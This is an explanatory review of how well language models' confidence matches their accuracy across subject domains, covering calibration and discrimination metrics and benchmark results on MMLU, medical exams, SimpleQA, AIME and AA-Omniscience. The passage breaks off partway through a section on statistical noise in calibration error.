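# How language model calibration varies across domains, and whether narrow fine-tuning improves it

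## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be reliable?

Language models answer questions on almost any subject, and their wrong answers usually read as fluently as their right ones. Users therefore have reason to want each answer to come with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. With this number, a system can pass doubtful questions to a stronger model, ask a person to check them, or decline to answer (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, *ConfidenceBench*, 2026).

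Reliability here means both calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other. It can also be well calibrated over a mixed set of questions but badly calibrated on every subject in the set.

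### Three sources of confidence

A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. Researchers use these probabilities to measure the model's confidence, and call this measure *token probability*. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as answers get longer. To correct for this, researchers often use the geometric mean, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines as the exponential of the average log probability per token.

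*Stated confidence* requires no access to the model's internals, because the user just asks for it. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used the prompt "provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer" as its baseline. *Sampling consistency* is the share of answers that agree when the model is asked the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA set of factual questions, used 100 repeats per question, but ten are more usual where cost matters.

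The three measures can disagree badly on a single question. Suppose a model with little information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan is asked for his birth year (the figures here are invented). It answers 1980 in two tokens, "19" with probability 0.98 and "80" with probability 0.30. The probability of the whole answer is 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.29, and the geometric mean of the two token probabilities is 0.54. When asked the same question ten times, the model answers 1980 three times, 1977 twice and five other years once each, so sampling consistency is 30%. When asked to state its confidence as a number, it writes 85%.

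The first two figures are close because sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. When the model answers directly, the share of repeated runs that give an answer approaches the probability of that whole answer. If the model writes out reasoning first, the two figures can differ, because the final digits may be nearly certain given the reasoning, while the reasoning itself changes from run to run.

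The example of Kang's birth year comes from Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They also use it to show that a model's confidence in incompatible claims can add up to more than 100%. Asked about each claim separately, a model might give 60% to a birth in 1980 and 60% to a birth in 1990, although both cannot be true. They attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that when a model has little information, including a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim.

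Each source of confidence has a weakness. Token probability partly measures how natural the wording is. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows easily from the one before. Stated confidence tends to cluster. In Xiong and colleagues' tests of models from 2023 and earlier, most values fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. Sampling consistency fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

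Whether a model appears overconfident also depends on how its confidence is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. The probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. With the bare question, the models appeared underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, while with the original prompt they appeared overconfident in all 20. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the source of the confidence and the prompt.

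This evidence doesn't show that any one source of confidence is best in general. In Ding's direct comparison on 50 GPQA questions, sampling consistency correlated slightly better with correctness than stated confidence did (0.31 against 0.21), but the intervals were wide and the model's stated confidence was usable on only 39 questions. In practice, the choice often depends on access and cost. Commercial providers frequently restrict token probabilities, and sampling means paying for several answers to every question.

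### Measuring calibration on twenty answers

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Nobody can check this directly, since a finite test has few answers at any exact value of p. The usual substitute sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each. A plot of accuracy against confidence over these bins is a reliability diagram, and a perfectly calibrated model lies on its diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into a number:

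ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N the total, aₖ the accuracy in the bin and cₖ its average confidence. Suppose a model answers twenty questions, using only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 |
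| 0.55 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.075 + 0.075 + 0.040 = 0.19, or 19 percentage points. Average confidence over the twenty answers is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.70, so the model is overconfident by 11 points overall. This gap is smaller than the ECE because the model is underconfident in the bottom row, which partly offsets its overconfidence in the others. Putting all twenty answers in one bin has the same effect and gives an ECE of 0.11. Small bins can instead exaggerate miscalibration, because chance alone can produce a 20-point gap in a bin of four answers.

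Two other measures avoid bins altogether. Write pᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ for the outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

On the twenty answers, the Brier score is 0.23 and the log loss is 0.70, and lower is better for both. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake. A wrong answer can add at most 1 to the Brier sum, while its log loss grows without limit as the confidence approaches 100%.

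The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, 14 right and 6 wrong answers make 84 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 35 pairs and the two tie in 28, so the AUROC is (35 + 14) / 84 = 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

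### Why honest reporting gives the lowest score

The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score exactly when the reported probabilities match the forecaster's real judgement. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the idea to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let q be the true chance that an answer is right and p the confidence that the model reports. With probability q the answer is right and the cost is (1 − p)², and otherwise the cost is p². The expected cost is

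q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, and the last term does not depend on p, so reporting anything other than the true chance raises the expected score. If q = 0.7, reporting 0.70 gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 0.95 gives a worse score of 0.27.

If a model gives probability p to an event whose true probability is q, its expected log loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope in p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, and this point is the minimum because the curve bends upwards. Guo and colleagues cite the more general result that a model minimizes expected log loss only if its probabilities match the true ones.

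Under either rule, an answer that turns out right scores better at 95% confidence than at 70%. Exaggeration still worsens the expected score, because over many answers it loses more on the wrong ones than it gains on the right ones.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules don't reward a model for reporting the true probability. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square, then at q = 0.7 a report of 0.70 would receive an average penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1.00 would receive only 0.30. The best policy would therefore be to claim certainty about anything more likely than not. ECE is flawed in a different way, because a model can bring it to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, regardless of each answer's true chance of being correct.

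### Calibration without discrimination

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two hypothetical models to show that a model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But because every answer has the same confidence, its AUROC is 0.5, and a user who has time to check only one answer in ten can't use the confidence to choose which. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.16, since the answers at 95% are all right and those at 60% are all wrong. But its AUROC is 1, and a threshold anywhere between the two values catches every mistake.

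Which model is better depends on the task. Weighing the probability of an error against its consequences requires calibrated confidence, while choosing which answers to review requires discrimination. The Brier score reflects both, and lower is better. Model B scores 0.074 against model A's 0.090, even though B makes twice as many mistakes.

Poor discrimination also makes it harder to filter out wrong answers by confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured P(True), the probability a model gives to "yes" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, for the open model Qwen3-8B on trivia questions. So many values were at the top of the scale that even the strictest threshold let through 24% of the wrong answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a similar failure in stated confidence, whose discrimination was near chance on some items. Simple classifiers reading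 the model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same items, so the activations contained information about the model's errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

Murphy's 1973 division of the Brier score, another result that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* recounts, puts the two properties into one equation:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

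Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy, so it is higher when accuracy differs more between levels. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. The twenty answers above give a score of 0.038 − 0.0175 + 0.21 = 0.2305. The calibration errors raised the score by more than the resolution lowered it, and the model would have done better, scoring 0.21, if it had given 70% confidence to every answer.

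Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence values after training without changing the model itself. According to *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), it can reduce only the miscalibration part of the loss, and better separation requires a confidence score that retains more information about the question. For example, temperature scaling, a common method, stretches or compresses all of a model's confidences with one parameter. In the multiple-choice tests of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it improved ECE but left AUROC unchanged because it preserves the order of the answers.

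A low Brier score does not prove good calibration, because the score also depends on accuracy and discrimination. ConfidenceBench ranks fifteen commercial models by Brier score on 200 multiple-choice questions and concludes that Claude Opus 4.6 is the best calibrated, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the most accurate. Both models scored 0.103 to three decimals, so the example is weak. A more telling result is that five of the fifteen models scored worse (higher) than 0.1875, the expected score of a program that picks one of four options at random and always reports 25% confidence. Such a program is perfectly calibrated but useless. Cacioli argues that AUROC, too, partly reflects how well a model performs on the questions, and proposes a ratio, the M-ratio, that corrects for this.

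### How two subjects can cancel

A model can be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated in each domain. Suppose it gives 80% confidence to each of its answers to 100 law questions and 100 mathematics questions, and gets 95 of the law questions and 65 of the mathematics questions right. It is right on 160 of the 200 questions, or 80%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) on the pooled set is zero. Yet it is underconfident by 15 points in law and overconfident by 15 points in mathematics. A lawyer who relies on the 80% figure wastes time checking answers that are nearly always right, while an engineer who relies on it for mathematics gets a wrong answer 35% of the time.

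The perfect score also depends more on the even mix of questions than on the model. If nine in ten questions are mathematics, accuracy falls to 68% and ECE rises to 12 points, even though the model gives the same answers with the same confidence.

If the model instead reports 95% confidence on every law answer and 65% on every mathematics answer, rather than 80% on both, pooled ECE stays at zero and so does not reflect the improvement. The pooled Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.1375, and pooled AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.73. Within each subject, AUROC is still 0.50 because all the answers have the same confidence. A respectable AUROC on a mixed test may therefore mean only that the model is more confident in an easy subject than in a hard one.

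This cancellation occurs in real models. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) combined five subjects from MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice exam, and obtained a pooled ECE of 0.02, although each subject had a larger ECE by itself. For LLaMA-65B, an open model from 2023, the pooled ECE over all 57 subjects was lower than the ECE of most individual subjects. Some of this gap is sampling noise, because MMLU has few questions per subject, but the researchers report the same pattern on a second benchmark with larger samples.

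Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out across groups of questions that don't correspond to named subjects. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) searched the outputs of twelve models on four benchmarks for groups of similar questions on which a model's confidence was consistently too high or consistently too low, without using subject labels. They found pronounced regions of over- and underconfidence for some combinations of model and benchmark, and a mostly uniform bias for others.

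### Fine-tuning, and two kinds of specialised model

One proposed remedy is to replace the general-purpose model with a smaller one specialised by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. Each training step compares the model's output with the desired text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that text more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights. For each selected weight matrix W, it trains only two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product BA to W as a correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%.

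The choice of training examples determines what kind of specialist fine-tuning produces, whichever method is used to update the weights. A task-tuned model learns from labelled examples of the one task it will perform, such as several thousand contract clauses labelled "enforceable" or "unenforceable". A domain-adapted model learns from the texts or questions of a whole field, such as court opinions, statutes and bar examination questions, and people then use it for many tasks, including some for which it never saw a labelled example. Both might be called a "legal model", but only the task-tuned model has trained on correct answers to the kind of question it will face, so evidence that its confidence is reliable does not automatically extend to the domain-adapted model.

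In both cases the training target is ordinary text or a label, whereas in confidence training it is the confidence itself. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) sampled ten answers per question and fine-tuned the model to state, as its confidence, the share that matched the most frequent answer.

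## How much does calibration differ between domains?

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU and found that GPT-3's average confidence in a subject could differ from its accuracy there by as much as 24 percentage points. Researchers have since compared many more models, but some measure discrimination and others calibration. A domain can rank well on one and badly on the other, so a ranking of domains is only meaningful if it specifies which property was measured.

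### Discrimination on six groups of MMLU subjects

The broadest comparison, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), measures discrimination. In March and April 2026, Cacioli tested 33 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test used 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six domains that together cover 56 of the 57 MMLU subjects. Cacioli asked each model for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, without asking it to reason first, and calculated an AUROC for each model in each domain.

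| Domain | Mean AUROC | Highest domain for | Lowest domain for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 models | 0 models |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The professional domain includes questions on law, medicine and accounting. Cacioli estimates the gap between it and the lowest domain at 0.098, with a 95% interval from 0.073 to 0.129.

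The top and bottom of this ranking are much more certain than the middle. When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, the professional domain ranked first every time, while formal reasoning and natural science each ranked in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. After correction for the number of comparisons, the professional domain scored significantly higher than every other domain except factual recall, and no other pair differed significantly. The order of the remaining domains varies widely between models. Social and moral questions, for example, rank third on average, yet they rank last for nine models, more often than any other domain.

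The professional domain ranks above both formal reasoning and natural science in 24 of the 33 models, including every model from Anthropic and OpenAI and every Gemini model. Most of the exceptions are Chinese models or small models from Google's Gemma 3 family, whose confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones in any domain. The professional domain ranks above the other two in most models even though the models' average accuracy was lowest there, at 82.8%. Average accuracy was highest in the humanities, at 92.2%.

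Differences between models are larger than differences between domains. Overall AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is no better than guessing, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, a range about three times the gap between the best and worst domain averages.

Some individual models appear to vary far more by domain than the averages do. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on professional questions and 0.485 on natural science, with non-overlapping intervals. Its confidence was useless for science questions, which can't be seen from its overall AUROC of 0.712. However, the run covered only 981 of the 1,500 questions, and Cacioli treats all such profiles as exploratory.

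The AUROC estimates are imprecise because strong models make few mistakes on MMLU, which leaves few wrong answers to compare with the right ones. Across the 198 combinations of model and domain, the median number of wrong answers is 20, and 28 combinations have fewer than ten. The median width of the 95% intervals is 0.202, about twice the gap between the best and worst domains. For example, GPT-5.4's formal reasoning score of 0.539 has an interval from 0.452 to 0.631, so its confidence there could be uninformative or moderately useful.

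Cacioli also split each model's questions into random halves. Overall AUROC was stable, with a correlation of 0.868 between halves across the models. A model's pattern of results across the six domains was not stable, with a median correlation between halves of 0.157 over 50 splits. A related calculation over 100 splits gave 0.076. Someone choosing a model can therefore use the study to compare overall discrimination, but not to find the subjects in which a particular model's confidence is trustworthy.

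An earlier version of the study, *Domain-level metacognitive monitoring in frontier LLMs* (2026), gave slightly different values: a mean AUROC of 0.742 for the professional domain, a median interval width of 0.199, and split-half correlations of 0.893 for overall AUROC and 0.184 for the profiles. In that version, a processing error entered a confidence of 50 when the software found none in a response, which affected 980 of the 1,500 responses from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B. Excluding these values raised that model's AUROC from 0.530 to 0.800. The order of the domains did not change.

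A more basic problem is that the six domains may not be meaningful groups of subjects. If they were, models whose confidence discriminates well in one science subject should tend to do so in the others. Cacioli found that subjects in the same domain were no more alike in this way than subjects in different domains, with an average correlation of 0.173 in both cases. The result for science is also weaker when subjects are ranked individually. Among 47 subjects with enough errors to analyse, professional subjects had an average rank of 19.6 and science subjects 21.1, while formal subjects were further down at 28.8. The professional subjects did not rank significantly above the other two groups combined.

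The ranking is also specific to stated confidence. Twenty of the models had taken a separate test in which they chose, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. How well a model's choices separated right from wrong answers was uncorrelated with its AUROC on MMLU. The two tests used different questions and response formats, so the result doesn't show which difference matters more.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers on clinical exams

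Medicine belongs to the domain with the best average in Cacioli's study, but an earlier test of medical questions found almost no discrimination between right and wrong answers. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) used 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 rephrased each question twice, bringing the total to 1,965. The twelve models tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet or earlier, about two years older than the newest models in Cacioli's study. Each model had to divide 100% of its confidence among the four options.

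Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Llama-3-70B had the largest difference in average confidence (59.5% against 53.6%), followed by GPT-4o (64.4% against 59.0%). Both differences are small compared with the spread within each group of answers (standard deviations of 14 to 24 points). Qwen2-7B, a small open model, was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Omar and colleagues report that the differences were similarly small across several specialties.

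Accuracy did vary by specialty, with GPT-4o answering 84.4% of the psychiatry questions correctly but only 70.9% in each of internal medicine and surgery. To be equally well calibrated in all three, it would need to be about 13 points more confident in psychiatry than in the other two. Its confidence may not vary that much, since it differs by only five points between right and wrong answers, but that gap doesn't show how much confidence differs between specialties.

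Comparing each model's average confidence with its accuracy gives a rough check of calibration:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Confidence when right minus when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | −4.3 points | +3.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | −10.8 | +5.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | −6.1 | +5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | +18.1 | +1.2 |
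| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | +33.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | +29.5 | −2.0 |

On the same medical questions, models ranged from 11 points underconfident to 33 points overconfident overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence was within five points of its accuracy, but its confidence would have given a doctor little help in deciding which answers to check.

Discrimination in medicine may have improved between 2024 and 2026, but the two studies are hard to compare. They use different questions and prompts as well as different models, and Cacioli's professional domain mixes medicine with other fields.

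### Medical exams, specific facts and competition mathematics

The largest measured differences in calibration come from comparing whole benchmarks. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to answer questions from three benchmarks and state their confidence in each answer. MedQA contains multiple-choice medical questions, SimpleQA contains short questions about specific facts without answer options, and AIME contains problems from an American mathematics competition. The models include GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-3, so they too predate the current generation.

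On MedQA, ECE ranged from 2.6% to 14.2%. On SimpleQA it ranged from 49.0% to 84.2%, so the best-calibrated model on specific facts was still far worse than the worst-calibrated model on medicine. Five of the twelve show the pattern:

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 2.6% | 29.9% | 52.7% | 66.7% | 17.6% |
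| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 3.5% | 21.4% | 70.5% | 11.7% | 73.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91.0% | 2.6% | 12.0% | 58.5% | 75.0% | 7.2% |
| Grok-3 Mini | 86.9% | 4.4% | 19.6% | 60.8% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Phi-4 | 80.8% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 84.1% | 15.0% | 84.7% |

All twelve models had their lowest ECE on MedQA, and ten had their highest on SimpleQA. How mathematics compares with these two varies by model. GPT-4o and GPT-oss-120B have nearly the same accuracy and calibration on MedQA, yet on AIME one has an ECE of 73.8% and the other 7.2%. The AIME figures have margins of error of 6 to 12 points, which are far too small to explain this difference. A model's good calibration in medicine is therefore a poor guide to its calibration in mathematics.

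The contrast between medicine and specific facts is harder to interpret because accuracy also differs greatly between them. A model with GPT-4o's accuracy that stated 95% confidence on every question would have an ECE of 3.7% on MedQA and 73.6% on SimpleQA, almost exactly what GPT-4o scored. On AIME its ECE would be 83.3%, somewhat above GPT-4o's actual figure. A model's ECE can therefore be very low in one domain and very high in another even if its confidence never changes. A user who took GPT-4o's confidence on MedQA at face value would still be about right on average, but the low ECE there isn't evidence that GPT-4o has any special awareness of what it knows about medicine.

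Two other differences between the benchmarks make it hard to compare calibration by subject. MedQA asks multiple-choice questions about a single profession, while SimpleQA asks open questions about assorted facts. A fair test would also ask open questions about medicine and multiple-choice questions about the facts in SimpleQA, but Wu and colleagues didn't include either.

Their main proposal is a new score, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which measures what would happen if a user acted on the model's confidence. Suppose the user accepts an answer only if the stated confidence s is at least some threshold t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), and declining earns nothing. With this penalty, accepting an answer breaks even exactly when its true chance of being right is t, so a more cautious user has a higher threshold. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives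 the answer a score of

s, if it is right, and

s + ln(1 − s), if it is wrong.

Under BAS, a right answer given at 95% confidence scores 0.95 and a wrong one scores −2.05. A model that reported zero confidence in everything would score 0, because the user would ignore its answers. A model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right, as with the Brier score and log loss.

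All twelve models scored above zero on MedQA, from 0.39 to 0.76, and below zero on SimpleQA, from −0.48 to −3.86. Averaged over the range of thresholds, a user who relied on the models' stated confidence would therefore have done better on MedQA than one who discarded every answer, but worse on SimpleQA. This makes the difference between domains more concrete than ECE does.

The size of the contrast depends partly on the prompt. Wu and colleagues also asked five of the models to give three candidate answers with a probability for each, and used the most probable one. On SimpleQA this raised the BAS of Llama 3.3 70B from −2.97 to −0.25, and that of GPT-4o-mini from −3.86 to −0.42. Accuracy barely changed. All five models' scores improved but stayed below zero.

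### Calibration in twenty medical specialties

Comparing specialties within a single exam avoids some of these problems because the format stays the same. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions for medical students. They tested GPT-5, its smaller versions GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these models were current in 2025, but their makers have since released newer ones. Each model answered a question and explained its answer, and the researchers then prompted it again to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.

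Averaged over the six models, ECE was lowest for questions about skin, at 0.041, and highest for social and preventive medicine, at 0.141. The models were also most accurate on skin and least accurate on social and preventive medicine, where they were consistently overconfident.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean ECE | Standard deviation of ECE across specialties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.019 |
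| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.063 |

In this sample, calibration varied a good deal between specialties for some models and little for others. GPT-4o's ECE varied about three times as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5's (last column). The models with the lowest average ECE also had the least variation between specialties. Accuracy was a poor guide to both average ECE and its variation, since Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration.

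ECE differs threefold between the best and worst specialties, but the lowest value is close to what chance alone would produce. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 89%, sampling error would put the measured accuracy about 2.5 points away from the true value on average. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an ECE of at least that size, and usually more once its answers are divided into bins. Boie and colleagues present their comparison as descriptive, without significance tests. They also did not control for difficulty, and they suggest that the social and preventive medicine questions may have less clear-cut answers.

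The researchers overstate the practical risk when they write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so a model that is always right but states 90% confidence also has an ECE of 0.10. The overconfidence in social and preventive medicine is a legitimate concern because the researchers also checked the direction of the miscalibration, which ECE doesn't show.

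### Guessing and abstaining in six fields

Users often care less about a number than about whether a model admits that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark that tests this in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. It has 6,000 short factual questions. Models answer without tools, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident. A second model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted, and the overall index is

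100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

An answer with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the expected number of right answers minus wrong ones. This is positive only if p is above one half, so the index rewards a model for answering when it is more likely right than wrong and for abstaining otherwise. Because the index tests only this decision, it doesn't measure whether answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model's score also depends heavily on how much it knows.

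The benchmark separates the two with a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right. At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, for an index of roughly −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer correctly, 36%, but guessed less often and had the best index of any model, 4.8. A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, and it must have declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly.

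The leading model at launch varied by field, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the benchmark. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. These rankings compare models within each field and reflect knowledge as well as willingness to abstain.

Overall scores have risen quickly since then. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an index of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. In October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. So the newest models now give many more right answers than wrong ones, which only three models did at launch.

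The leaderboard is less informative about differences between domains. Artificial Analysis normalises the scores in each field, so the best model in law and the best model in health are both at the top of the scale. A law firm can use these scores to choose between models, but not to learn whether models in general guess more recklessly about law than about health, because the normalisation removes that difference.

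### Putting a known probability into words

In all of these tests, the model has to judge its own answer. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, instead tested only how models describe a probability they are given. They gave nine models lists of 100 numerical risk estimates and asked them to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The same numbers appeared in six contexts: floods, cancer, severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights. The models also used a second list of phrases to describe how uncertain the estimate was.

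The researchers' calibration score measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, which differs from the usual meaning of calibration. It also penalizes a model that leaves some phrases unused, and the best possible score is 1. GPT-5.4 reached 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.78. No model exceeded 0.40 for describing uncertainty.

Context changed the scores of most models, even though the underlying probabilities were the same. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with scores that hardly changed between contexts. No context was consistently easier or harder, and grouping contexts by how much was at stake, or by whether the event affected one person or many, revealed no pattern either. When models received summary statistics instead of having to work them out from the list, their scores varied less between contexts but did not improve.

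This result suggests one way calibration could differ between domains even if a model knows each domain equally well. If the word "cancer" alone can change how a model describes a 35% risk, it might also change how the model describes its own 35% chance of being right. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over, and most of the affected models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters). GPT-5.4 was steady across these contexts, which suggests that the effect may matter less for the strongest models. But its uneven scores in Cacioli's study suggest that its confidence in its own answers still isn't equally good in every field.

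### Which orderings recur

The most consistent result is that recent models have fairly low calibration error on medical multiple-choice questions. Wu and colleagues measured ECEs of 3% to 14% on MedQA, and Boie and colleagues found averages of 6% to 13% on a different exam with mostly newer models. The weaker models that Omar and colleagues tested were badly overconfident on similar questions, so calibration depends on the model as well as the subject. The much larger errors on SimpleQA appeared in all twelve models but in only one of these studies.

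The finding that discrimination is better in professional knowledge than in formal reasoning and natural science also comes from one study and one benchmark. It holds up well when the questions are resampled, but Cacioli says the necessary next test is to repeat the study on other questions. Clinical results from Omar and colleagues show that the finding doesn't extend to every model or every way of asking.

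The ranking of other domains depends on whether the measure is discrimination or calibration. Factual recall had the second-highest AUROC on MMLU, but factual questions had the worst calibration in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. Mathematics and formal reasoning had the worst discrimination on MMLU, while calibration on AIME ranged from good to terrible depending on the model. Only Boie and colleagues ranked medical specialties by calibration, so there is no other ranking to compare with theirs.

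## How can a real difference between domains be told from noise?

A model can get different calibration scores in two domains even if its confidence is equally reliable in both, because the scores also depend on which questions happen to be in the test, how researchers grade the answers, which metric they use and how they ask for confidence. Any of these can also hide a real difference.

### Calibration error from chance alone

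On a finite test, even a perfectly calibrated model usually has an expected calibration error (ECE) above zero. ECE averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so gaps that arise by chance add up across bins instead of cancelling.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 250 questions, all with confidence close to 80%, and a researcher sorts them by confidence into ten bins of 25. True accuracy is then about 80% in every bin, but measured accuracy varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

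√(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08.

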